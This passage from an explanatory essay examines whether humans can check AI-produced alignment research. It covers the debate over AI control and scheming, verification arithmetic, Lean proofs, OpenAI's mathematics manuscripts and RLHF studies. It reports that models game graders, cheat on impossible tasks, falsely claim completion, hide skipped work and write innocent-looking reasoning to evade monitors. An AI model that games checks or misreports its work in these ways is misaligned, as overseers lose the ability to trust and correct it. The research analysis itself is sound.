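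A partial fix could make the remaining errors harder to see. One commenter distinguishes an AI that isn't trying very hard from one that tries and makes innocent mistakes. People notice the lack of effort because it also shows up on easy tasks. If developers fixed it, their models would seem well aligned, but they might still produce wrong solutions to hard alignment problems that look right to both the users and the models themselves. On this view, the "weak AI" of the previous objection is the more dangerous kind.

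### The case for putting scheming first

In a comment under the original post, Shlegeris called Wentworth's argument a reasonable account of the main limitations of control, but "very unconvincing" as a reason to give control less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. He thinks that stopping early AI systems from escaping, or from sabotaging research on a massive scale, is a robustly good way to reduce risk. He regards this as common sense, and feels that sceptics who would ignore deliberate subversion bear some of the burden of proof. He also acknowledged that he had never justified in detail a numerical estimate of how much the problem matters.

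The two men are partly answering different questions. Wentworth claims that most of the risk lies elsewhere, and Shlegeris could accept this and still want a fifth of the effort to go into control. Another commenter tried to settle the matter with made-up numbers. In this model, successful scheming by early AI brings disaster with a probability of 10%, and if the world gets through that stage, superintelligence brings it with a probability of 99%. The chance of surviving both is

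0.90 × 0.01 = 0.9%.

The commenter assumed that a billion dollars spent on either stage multiplies the odds of surviving that stage by the same factor. If that factor is 2, a billion spent on control raises the odds of surviving the first stage from 9:1 to 18:1, and the overall chance of survival from 0.9% to about 0.95%. A billion spent on aligning superintelligence raises the odds of surviving the second stage from 1:99 to 2:99, and the overall chance from 0.9% to about 1.8%.

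The commenter concluded that both fields deserve billions and presented this as the opposite of Wentworth's conclusion. Both do look worth the money if humanity's survival is at stake. But the billion spent on alignment buys nearly 19 times as much, which supports Wentworth's order of priorities. This advantage comes from assuming that the second stage is 99% risky. If it were also 10% risky, the two would be equally good buys, and control would be the better one if its problems were easier to make progress on.

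Wentworth later explained that he did not reply to Shlegeris's comment because he thought Shlegeris had not said much in it. He was content not to argue about their disagreement over early scheming, since "not every debate is worth having".

Other people have supplied parts of the missing argument. Greenblatt, who works on control himself, names several caricatures of the future. In "Slopolis", the hardest safety problem is that very capable AIs do poor work that looks good. In "Schemeria", it is clear that AIs are often scheming, and in "Lurkville", they scheme without getting caught. He thinks Slopolis is the most likely of these when AI systems fully automate AI research, if they still use current designs, partly because models now do much of their reasoning in text that people can read. But he thinks developers will probably move to reasoning or memory that people cannot read before then,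 which would make him worry much more about scheming. At much higher levels of capability, he would worry about scheming either way.

He also doubts that the two dangers are separate. Companies prefer training methods that produce models that behave well in use. If training rewards cheating, companies will therefore favour models that cheat in training but behave well elsewhere, as a schemer would. A company could get rid of visible slop and end up with a schemer, which is worse.

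The order in which AIs gain abilities also matters. Carlsmith expects that an AI able to seize control from humans could also do first-rate alignment research. One commenter disagreed, thinking that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities would be more likely to take power than to do alignment research. If the commenter is right, developers will have to deal with scheming before they can get any research worth reviewing.

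Critics of control ask what developers would do with an AI once they had it under control. If developers have it invent whole new research programmes for superintelligence, the results will be as hard to check as Wentworth fears. A defender of control replied that the AIs would have to be trustworthy and good enough to replace the humans who work on safety, but would not have to be superintelligent or invent new research programmes. This is close to Leike's position, and if it is right, people would have to check work much closer to what they already understand.

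A control researcher in the same discussion said that AI control includes getting useful research out of scheming AIs, but admitted that the field had mostly studied the simpler problem of preventing sudden catastrophes. Getting useful research out of AIs that are not scheming falls outside the field, so others would have to work on slop from those AIs, regardless of whether slop or scheming is the greater danger.

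### Where the views part

Experiments and records of current AI use can help answer the first six of these questions. The last two depend more on how companies behave and what future systems are like.

- Can people judge alignment research more easily than they can produce it, as Leike's plan requires?
- Does training by reward make models better at looking right than at being right?
- How often does work that has passed a check turn out to be bad, and does the share rise or fall as models improve?
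- Can AI assistance make reviewers good enough to judge conceptual research?
- Does skill on checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones? Commercial pressure would help alignment research far more if it did.
- Would anyone find the errors in AI-generated alignment research before a developer relied on it?
- Would a laboratory hold off if its own AI said "I don't know"?
- How likely are early AI systems to scheme, and how easily could developers catch them?

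## Is checking work easier than producing it?

Leike's plan depends on people finding it easier to judge an alignment idea than to come up with one. Some problems are far easier to check than to solve. A hard Sudoku can take an hour of trial and error, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute or two by confirming that each row, column and box contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. John Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives a more extreme example. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and reveals only the product, recovering the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

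### Problems that come with a test

Computer scientists call the class of such problems NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a short piece of evidence, called a certificate, that a computer can check quickly. Here "short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. For "Does this Sudoku have a solution?", the certificate is a completed grid. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, some questions have answers that are quick to check but slow to find.

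The conjecture that P ≠ NP implies only that when answers are easy to check, producing them can be harder. People often treat it as support for a general rule that checking is easier than producing, but in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth objects that NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check. The conjecture also assumes an exact test that everyone accepts, which fuzzy tasks lack.

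His counterexample is writing a computer program that halts instead of running forever. Anyone can write one, for instance a program that prints "hello" and stops. But no method can work out, for every program someone might submit, whether it halts.

Several commenters thought this comparison was unfair, because the producer can choose the simplest possible program while the checker has to handle every possible program. One pointed out that the producer had given no reason to believe the program halts. A checker could demand a proof and send back any program whose proof was too hard to follow.

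Another commenter gives the example of multiplying two large primes. The multiplication is easy, but someone who sees only the product will find it very hard to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer also supplies the primes, the check becomes easy. So the difficulty of checking depends partly on what the producer has to supply along with the answer.

It is much easier to supply a certificate for "this plan has a flaw" than for "this plan has no flaws", because a critic can point to a flaw but not to the absence of one. That makes it hard to confirm an AI's verdict that a paper is missing nothing. In complexity theory, questions whose "no" answers have short certificates belong to a class called co-NP. One commenter compared these questions to asking whether a plan is free of a hidden, dangerous message. Finding the message would prove that the answer is no, but reading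 a harmless plan does not prove that the answer is yes.

Leike's favourite example uses the easier half of this problem. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he says that people miss subtle bugs in a large body of code, but can judge fairly easily whether something is a bug once another model points it out. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the same argument about security holes in his replies to Wentworth. A third person objected that a developer who fixes each reported flaw and asks again must still decide whether to believe the model once it reports none. (Debate and related methods try to make that silence more informative by rewarding an opponent for finding flaws.)

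### How good the check has to be

Christiano thinks most people's belief that checking is easier than producing comes mostly from everyday experience and little from complexity theory. For example, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He regards Wentworth's hard-to-judge programs as borderline cases that a customer can refuse, just as someone who asks for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall and gets one of 6.000001 inches can ask for a taller pile.

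Wentworth replied that reviewing papers looks easy only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. He expected that almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegation needs only a "meaningful probability" of catching bad work.

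How reliable a check needs to be depends on what happens when it misses bad work. A meaningful probability of catching bad work can deter a fraudster who fears prison, and it can improve software that engineers will keep repairing for years. But a developer who relies on a flawed safety assessment to build a much more powerful system may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

The two also disagreed about what would count as evidence. Christiano had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out, and he had not seen an attack that stayed hard to recognise. Wentworth thought that people would mostly fail to notice such cases even if they were common, and that not having seen any therefore proved little. Christiano suggested looking for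 flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, in fields where somebody can eventually show who is right, for example by breaking into the system. This seems a fair answer for software, but alignment research on superintelligence has no comparable way to settle an argument safely.

In a 2024 essay, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that disagreement over whether checking work is easier than producing it explains most of the differences between his and Christiano's views on AI. He says that most of the things he has bought for his house are worse than they should be in ways he did not notice. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that don't affect what people buy. He expects people who delegate alignment research to get similar results, because they don't know what to look for. A commenter who looked closely at popular products mostly found clever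 features instead, and pointed out that a purchase only has to make the buyer's life better.

Both could be right about the fridge, because choosing one is far easier than building one, but a buyer can still miss that it wastes electricity. Leike needs checking to be both easier than producing and good enough in absolute terms, and the first does not guarantee the second.

Even when a product fails, it may be hard to find the mistake. Wentworth imagines an expensive, one-off product that works only if all 100 workers do their jobs correctly. If it fails, a worker who built one connector won't know whether the connector was at fault, and finding out would be a large project in itself.

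Jason Wei's 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* is much more optimistic about AI, but it agrees with Wentworth that checking work can be either easier or harder than producing it. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

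Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions that make a task easier to verify: everyone agrees what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. He expects AI to solve every solvable problem that meets all five within a few years. When researchers judge what an experiment on today's models implies about a successor, they clearly lack an agreed standard for a good answer and a way to check one in seconds, and the results of their checks probably don't track quality closely.

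He also observes that preparation can make checking easier. Answer keys make competition mathematics easier to check, and thorough tests do the same for code. But someone has to write them first, which requires knowing what a right answer looks like.

### When sound work is rare

Even a fairly good check can leave a developer with mostly bad research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI writes 1,000 proposals for aligning a stronger system and that 20 of them are sound. Reviewers pass 95% of the sound proposals and 10% of the unsound ones. That gives 19 sound proposals and 98 unsound ones, so only about 16% of the proposals that pass are sound.

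If 20 of 1,000 proposals are sound, and reviewers pass 95% of the sound ones and 10% of the unsound ones, then 19 sound and 98 unsound proposals pass. The review is useful, because it raises the share of sound proposals from 2% to 16%. In general, a review multiplies the odds that a proposal is sound by t/f, where t is the share of sound work that passes and f is the share of unsound work that passes. Here that factor is 0.95/0.10, or 9.5. For 90% of the passed proposals to be sound, the factor would have to be 441, which requires cutting f to about 0.2%. Getting better at recognising good work would hardly help, because passing all 20 sound proposals would raise the share only from 16% to 17%.

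| Sound proposals out of 1,000 | False-pass rate | Sound proposals passed | Unsound proposals passed | Share of passed proposals that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 19 | 98 | 16% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 19 | 2 | about 90% |
| 20 | 40% | 19 | 392 | under 5% |
| 500 | 10% | 475 | 50 | about 90% |

The third row shows what could happen if the AI, or the process that trains it, got better at satisfying these reviewers. Their false-pass rate rises to 40%, and fewer than 1 in 20 of the proposals they pass are sound. In the last row the reviewers are no better than in the first, but half of the AI's proposals are sound. The same review can be adequate for a good researcher's work and far too unreliable for finding the good ideas in a huge, mostly bad set. This is a problem for Leike's hope of finding the best of a million.

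Repeating the review helps less when reviewers make the same mistakes. If three reviews were independent, only 0.1% of the unsound proposals, or about one, would pass all of them, along with 17 of the 20 sound ones. But suppose 49 of the 98 unsound proposals that passed the first review rely on a mistake that every reviewer makes. Further reviews will never remove those 49, so the share of passing proposals that are sound can't rise above 20 out of 69, or 29%.

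### Stopping at the first answer that passes

The same arithmetic applies when an AI works on one problem and keeps trying until the reviewers are satisfied. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and q the chance that it is wrong and passes. If each attempt is independent, the first answer to pass is right with probability

p / (p + q).

With the original numbers, p is 1.9% and q is 9.8%, so the probability is again 16%. On average, an answer passes after about 9 attempts, while the first sound one appears after about 50. A faster computer gets through the attempts sooner but doesn't change the probability. This is why Wentworth expects a search for an argument that will satisfy an alignment team to end at a bad one. This reasoning requires convincing wrong answers to be more common than right ones (q > p). That is plausible for an unsolved problem, but nobody has measured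 it for alignment.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured how reliably tests catch wrong code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had language models write many solutions to short programming problems, then ran the solutions that passed the standard tests through a much larger set of hidden tests. One problem asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. One solution wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers but passed the standard tests, because those tests contained only whole numbers.

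The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the more of its passing solutions were wrong. This limits how much repeated attempts can help. Even with unlimited computing power, several weaker models could not have matched one attempt by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

More attempts made the answers less trustworthy because the problems differed in difficulty. The models solved the easy ones in the first few attempts, and on the hard ones that remained, a solution that finally passed was more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues then set the penalty for accepting a wrong answer at four times the benefit of a right one. For all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted, the best policy was to give up after at most five attempts, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, the best policy was to make no attempts.

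The numbers are outdated, since current models are far stronger and the tasks were simple. Reliability also fell at different rates in different models, and the researchers could not explain why. But the ceiling follows from p / (p + q), so it applies to any judge that sometimes passes wrong answers.

Unlike polished slop, the wrong solutions that passed were also messier than correct ones and broke the requested naming and formatting rules more often, which would have given a human reader a small clue that something was wrong. Presumably this is because the solutions were checked only by tests, which did not reward code for looking good.

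### Machine-checked proof

Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as an exception, because a proof checker never accepts an invalid proof. The first proof to pass is therefore always valid, and a developer can safely let an AI keep trying until one does. A checker that sometimes rejects valid proofs only wastes time.

The best-known such tool is Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Someone writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean, and a program checks that each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved, regardless of how persuasive the proof looks to a person. Authors can mark a gap with the word "sorry", so readers can easily check for missing steps. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems, with a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs had no "sorry" gaps.

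Lean does not check that the theorem means what its author intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Someone who forgets this can prove a statement that would be false in ordinary arithmetic. An author can also give a theorem contradictory conditions, from which any conclusion follows. People therefore have to read the definitions and the theorem and judge whether they match the original question. This is usually far less work than checking the whole proof, but people can misjudge the match and accept a wrong answer even if every step of the proof is valid.

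Writing and verifying a formal proof can also take less time than finding the solution. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said the model took about 88 hours to find its solution, and writing and verifying the formal version took another 17, about a fifth as long. This is one case, and the figures are OpenAI's own.

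### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Mathematicians had to check the others by reading them.

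A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. The company also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says that experts found the error. Trying to formalize the full proofs in Lean would have exposed it before publication.

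A day is far too short for specialists to read hundreds of research papers, so the low rate of withdrawals, three out of 722 (0.4%), may not reflect how many contain errors. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) describes a slow start to the checking. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, found seven that seemed relevant, and said that only one had a formal verification. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the 40 or so pages of abstracts. The average result had used computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and an expert could easily spend longer than that checking a result without a formal proof.

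The first of those Infobae articles also reports that mathematicians judged the manuscripts differently. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. He was commenting on the writing, and a badly written proof can still be correct. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was most worried about the results without Lean proofs.

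If Sutherland is right, sound work is common among these manuscripts, which puts them much closer to the last row of the table than to the first. This case is therefore easier than the one Wentworth fears. The errors still matter, because mathematicians who build on an unchecked result can repeat its mistakes, as happened in the two dependent manuscripts. Alex Townsend of Cornell University was not surprised that an error had spread, and thought OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first.

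Alignment researchers could ask for formal proofs too, as a commenter on Wentworth's 2024 essay suggested. This would help with the mathematical parts of their work.

Wentworth objects that a proof can be no better than its assumptions. He imagines an AI that gives him a mathematical proof that a certain fridge is the best one for him, according to his own long-term values. He could not verify it, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof describes them correctly. A proof that a future AI system is safe would have the same weakness. Lean could confirm that the conclusion follows from a formal definition of "safe" and a formal description of the system, but people would have to judge whether the definition captured what they cared about and whether the description was accurate. There is not yet an agreed mathematical definition of a safe AI, as there is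 of a prime number.

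## Does training reward looking right over being right?

Most fuzzy tasks have no equivalent of Lean, so the grader is a person or another model, and both make mistakes. Random mistakes mostly just slow training, because the model cannot learn to cause them. But if the grader regularly gives high marks to a certain kind of bad answer, the model learns to give that kind of answer more often.

### How a grader's mistakes spread

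Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model works on hard research questions and gives four kinds of answer. The grader approves most of the sound answers and nearly as many of the convincing wrong ones. It dislikes admissions of failure and catches almost every obvious mistake. In each round, training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its approval rate, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 100%. (Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they push in the same direction.)

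| Kind of answer | Approval rate | Share at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 5% | 18% | 27% |
| Wrong but convincing | 80% | 15% | 48% | 64% |
| Honest admission of failure | 20% | 30% | 24% | 8% |
| Obviously wrong | 5% | 50% | 10% | 1% |

The model has improved, since 27% of its answers are now sound. But its approval rate has risen from 25% to 77%, so a developer who watches only that rate will greatly overestimate the improvement. Most of the model's admissions of failure have also disappeared, so the developer has less warning of where not to rely on it.

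With these numbers, more training eventually helps. The ratio of sound answers to convincing wrong ones grows by a factor of 90/80 each round, and sound answers become more common after ten rounds. If the two approval rates were swapped, perhaps because sound answers to hard questions come with awkward caveats, the sound answers would eventually disappear. A grader can therefore make many mistakes and still train a good model, as long as it scores sound work above the best imitations, but nobody can be confident that it does so on a hard-to-check task.

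### An experiment with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training a model on human ratings or on another model's predictions of those ratings. The researchers trained small models on two tasks with known answers, so they could compare how often the models were right with how often people thought they were right.

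In the reading task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. A second model graded the result. Wen and colleagues tried two graders, one trained on people's general preferences between chatbot answers and the other on human judgements of arguments about these passages. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. A pilot study had found that people mostly check programs by running a couple of simple tests, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

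People then judged the model's answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after training, without knowing which version had written them. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task | Change in human approval | False-pass rate before and after | Judges' error rate before and after |
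|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general grader | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific grader | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

True accuracy barely changed in any of the three. A judge guessing at random on the reading questions would have been wrong 50% of the time, less often than the 58.5% in the second row. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-pass rates only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise does not come from the trained model failing on different questions.

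Lack of effort doesn't explain the results either. When checking programs, judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it. Its programs had more tangled logic, so judges struggled to follow the code and relied on testing instead. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier version's program passed 58.3% of the full set. In the reading task, both versions made up evidence, but the trained model's made-up evidence was more believable and its arguments contained fewer contradictions.

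When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. That comparison makes it more likely that the flawed graders caused the problem.

### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, examined the code for the reading task and found that the training program cut the passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 482. GPT-4o judged that between 86% and 89% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to settle the question. The graders did not see the passage. Usually, then, neither the model nor the grader could tell which answer was right, so the model had little to learn except persuasion. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever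 the question.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the version with the general grader, but gave the full passage to both the model and the grader, switched to a newer model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, it no longer fell as the score rose, so the run did not meet their test for reward hacking. The original paper counted it as a failure when people approved more answers without more of them being right. This run might still have failed by that standard, but Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study to find out.

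In a reply printed with the critique, the original researchers say they hid the passage from the task-specific grader to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They add that many companies cut their inputs in the same way. Both points are reasonable, but according to the critics the paper mentions neither feature, and it describes its training as standard.

The programming result holds up better to criticism. The program cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the result is statistically the weakest of the three. It comes from only ten judges and has a p-value of 0.049, meaning that chance alone would produce a rise at least this large nearly 5% of the time.

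The study is therefore poor evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. Together with the critique, it supports the narrower claim that training rewards being right when the model can find the right answer and the grader can recognise it, but selects for persuasion when neither can. Judging what an experiment on today's models implies about a much stronger successor looks closer to the second case, as does answering questions about a passage with nine-tenths of it missing.

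### When a model does the grading

Developers who want to train a model on research reports or legal analysis cannot pay experts to read every attempt. They can instead have another model score each attempt against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain. A rubric makes grading more consistent and the criteria explicit, but some criteria are much easier to judge from the text than others.

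Suppose a rubric for research reports has ten items worth a point each. Eight are for things on the page, such as a clear hypothesis, a description of the method and a discussion of limitations. The other two are for a correct analysis and a conclusion that follows from it, which the grader can judge reliably only by redoing the work. A polished report with a wrong analysis scores at least 8. An honest report that the experiment failed has no results to present and may score 6. A limitations section can also earn its point without helping the reader. Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research mentions agents that listed an omission as a limitation without making clear that they had simply skipped part of the task.

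A quirk in a model grader can spread to the models trained with it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recounts an example that OpenAI reported. OpenAI had built a grader to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and the grader happened to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models learned to mention them, OpenAI trained further models on the results, and several versions of ChatGPT became fixated on goblins. A grader that slightly overrated confident summaries would spread confidence in the same way, but people might take much longer to complain because excess confidence is harder to spot than excess goblins.

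OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this more directly. As Rogero describes it, the researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model on statements about what users and developers preferred and what the grading algorithm rewarded. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured what the grader rewarded, and did so more as its training progressed. This suggests that training can teach a model a general tendency to satisfy its grader, as well as particular tricks that score well.

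Adding another grader can lead a model to hide its cheating instead of stopping. A second model can read the first one's written reasoning for signs of cheating. Rogero cites an experiment in which developers made this monitor part of the reward, and the models could learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while they went on cheating. In another experiment, at Anthropic, a model that had learned to reward hack also became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so anyone who checked only the chats would have concluded that the training had worked.

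As Rogero describes them, these experiments make it more plausible that rubric-trained models oversell their research, but they don't establish how large the effect is. They also don't measure whether people approve more bad work after the training, which is what Wen and colleagues tried to measure.

### What happens on impossible tasks

Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on tasks with no solution, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed completion 29% of the time. They treat such tasks as the extreme end of a pattern in which bad behaviour gets worse as tasks get harder. The two figures measure different behaviours, so they do not show which model is more honest.

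Anthropic runs its coding test both with its default instructions and with an added instruction not to cheat. All Things How, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* and *Reward Hacking* republish the results from Anthropic's system cards, the reports in which the company describes how it tested its models.

| Model | Attempted cheating by default | With an instruction not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
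| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

All eight figures are multiples of 2.5%, as they would be if each came from 40 attempts. If so, the gap between 45% and 37.5% is only three attempts and could easily be chance. Opus 4.7's fall from 45% to 12.5% is much harder to explain by chance.

The same model cheats much less on the same tasks when told not to, so lack of skill cannot explain why it cheats by default. But instructions do not reliably prevent cheating. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, *Reward Hacking* reports a cheating rate for Opus 4.6 of 24% with neutral instructions and 31.6% with an instruction not to cheat. In 2025 METR, another organisation that tests AI models, found that adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate on one task at 80%,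 and that asking for only the methods the task's designer intended raised it to 95%.

Apollo Research produced the figure for GPT-5.5. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles* reports that the rate for the model's predecessor, GPT-5.4, was only 7%, and that OpenAI saw a similar pattern when it monitored its own coding agents.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports that the next generation has a greater tendency to go beyond what the user intended. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that in about 0.25% of coding tasks taken from OpenAI's employees, one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as making up research results. This rate can't be compared with the 29%, because these were ordinary tasks, most of which presumably had a solution.

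### Whether the problem is growing

Rogero finds that reward hacking has become more sophisticated. Early systems stumbled on simple loopholes, whereas recent ones reason explicitly about how to fool the grader and often look for another way when someone blocks the first. METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of one benchmark. In a June 2026 audit of another Claude model, the coding company Cursor judged that the model had reached 63% of its successful solutions on a software benchmark by finding an existing answer.

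He says the evidence is mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark paper, found the same, except among Claude models, while another benchmark, SpecBench, gave the opposite result. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model tested with the same setup.

Differences in task difficulty may explain some of this. Rogero cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which models that behaved well on the standard tasks sometimes started cheating again on harder versions. Greenblatt points out that a fixed set of tasks gets easier for each new model, so the cheating rate on it can fall even if the new model cheats just as often on work at the edge of its ability. Alignment research is likely to be at that edge.

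These trends are based on cheating that somebody caught, usually on tasks with a test that could expose it, so they are much weaker evidence about bad work that looks fine to every grader.

### What causes apparent-success-seeking

Greenblatt suspects that apparent-success-seeking comes mainly from poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training. Part of his evidence is that his agents tended to skip the trickier parts of a job, where a failure would have been obvious, without saying so. Training would teach this behavior if the grader penalized visible failures but overlooked omissions.

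He has also heard that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversells its work less than Anthropic's models but is less competent at loosely specified tasks. He tentatively attributes this to Anthropic training its models more on work that is hard to grade, which makes them better at such work but also gives them more practice at getting past graders. The comparison fits his hypothesis, but it is hearsay, and the two companies differ in many other ways.

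Lack of ability could produce some of the same behaviour. An agent that misunderstands a requirement will break it without noticing, and a model that cannot tell good research from bad will sincerely report bad research as a success. Greenblatt thinks his examples reflect a mix of the two causes. But when he asked agents whether they had followed all their instructions, they typically admitted immediately that they had not, which is hard to explain as simple misunderstanding.

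Training might also reward models for finishing early. A penalty on length or cost would do this, and so might a limited context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once). If agents in training failed whenever they filled the window, they would learn to finish before that happened. Greenblatt often saw Opus 4.5 finish just before it filled its window of 200,000 tokens. Opus 4.6 has a window of a million tokens and tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000. Being close to the limit therefore can't be the whole explanation, although a habit learned in training with a smaller window might persist.

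Neither pressure explains why the agents kept quiet about the missing work, because reporting that a third of it was missing would have added only one sentence. Their silence would make sense if graders penalized admitted gaps more than hidden ones.

OpenAI attributes GPT-5.6's behaviour partly to "overeagerness to complete the task". An overeager agent breaks rules because it is trying to finish, whereas an agent that seeks apparent success may give up and say it has finished. On an impossible task, the two can be hard to tell apart.

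Better grading might not remove the problem completely. Greenblatt isn't sure how much would remain if developers perfected the rewards on their current training tasks, because habits learned there could carry over badly to other work. Models can also learn the wrong lesson without being trained by reward. Rogero describes a system trained on labelled chest scans to detect pneumonia. It learned to recognise which hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

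### Evidence that would separate the causes

The cleanest test of Greenblatt's hypothesis would be to train several copies of one model on the same hard-to-check tasks, with graders of different quality. Experts with plenty of time would then check each copy's work against its description of that work. If overselling fell as the graders improved, poor grading would be a cause. Wen and colleagues ran a small version of this test when they rewarded correctness instead. The critics' rerun is less informative here because it changed the information available to the model as well as to the grader.

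Developers could also vary the length penalty and the size of the context window separately. If a model trained with no length penalty and ample room still concealed unfinished work, neither factor could be the main cause of the concealment. If the only change were that it stopped early less often, the two factors would explain the laziness but not the dishonesty.

To test whether bad work comes from a lack of ability, researchers need to know whether the model could tell the work was bad when it handed it in. What the model says when asked afterwards is weak evidence. Greenblatt doubts that Opus 4.5's account of its own motives means much more than another AI's reading of the same transcript. The reasoning a model writes as it works is more useful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card reports that monitors that could read the model's reasoning were substantially more informative than monitors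 that saw only its actions. When its reasoning ran to 50,000 characters, GPT-5.5 followed instructions about the form of that reasoning in only 0.2% of cases, so it probably can't disguise long reasoning at will. In Thaman's benchmark, 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

Subtler failures may leave no such trace. Wen and colleagues tried to detect their model's wrong programs from its internal activity. The method did little better than guessing, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. The model may have had no internal sign that its programs were wrong, or the method may have measured the wrong sign.

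Outsiders can run the tests on finished models, but only developers can see which tasks, graders and penalties shaped the training. Developers could measure the rate of false completion claims at successive stages of training and publish it alongside the model's scores from the grader. This would show whether false claims became more common as the scores rose.

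## How often does work that passes a check turn out to be bad?

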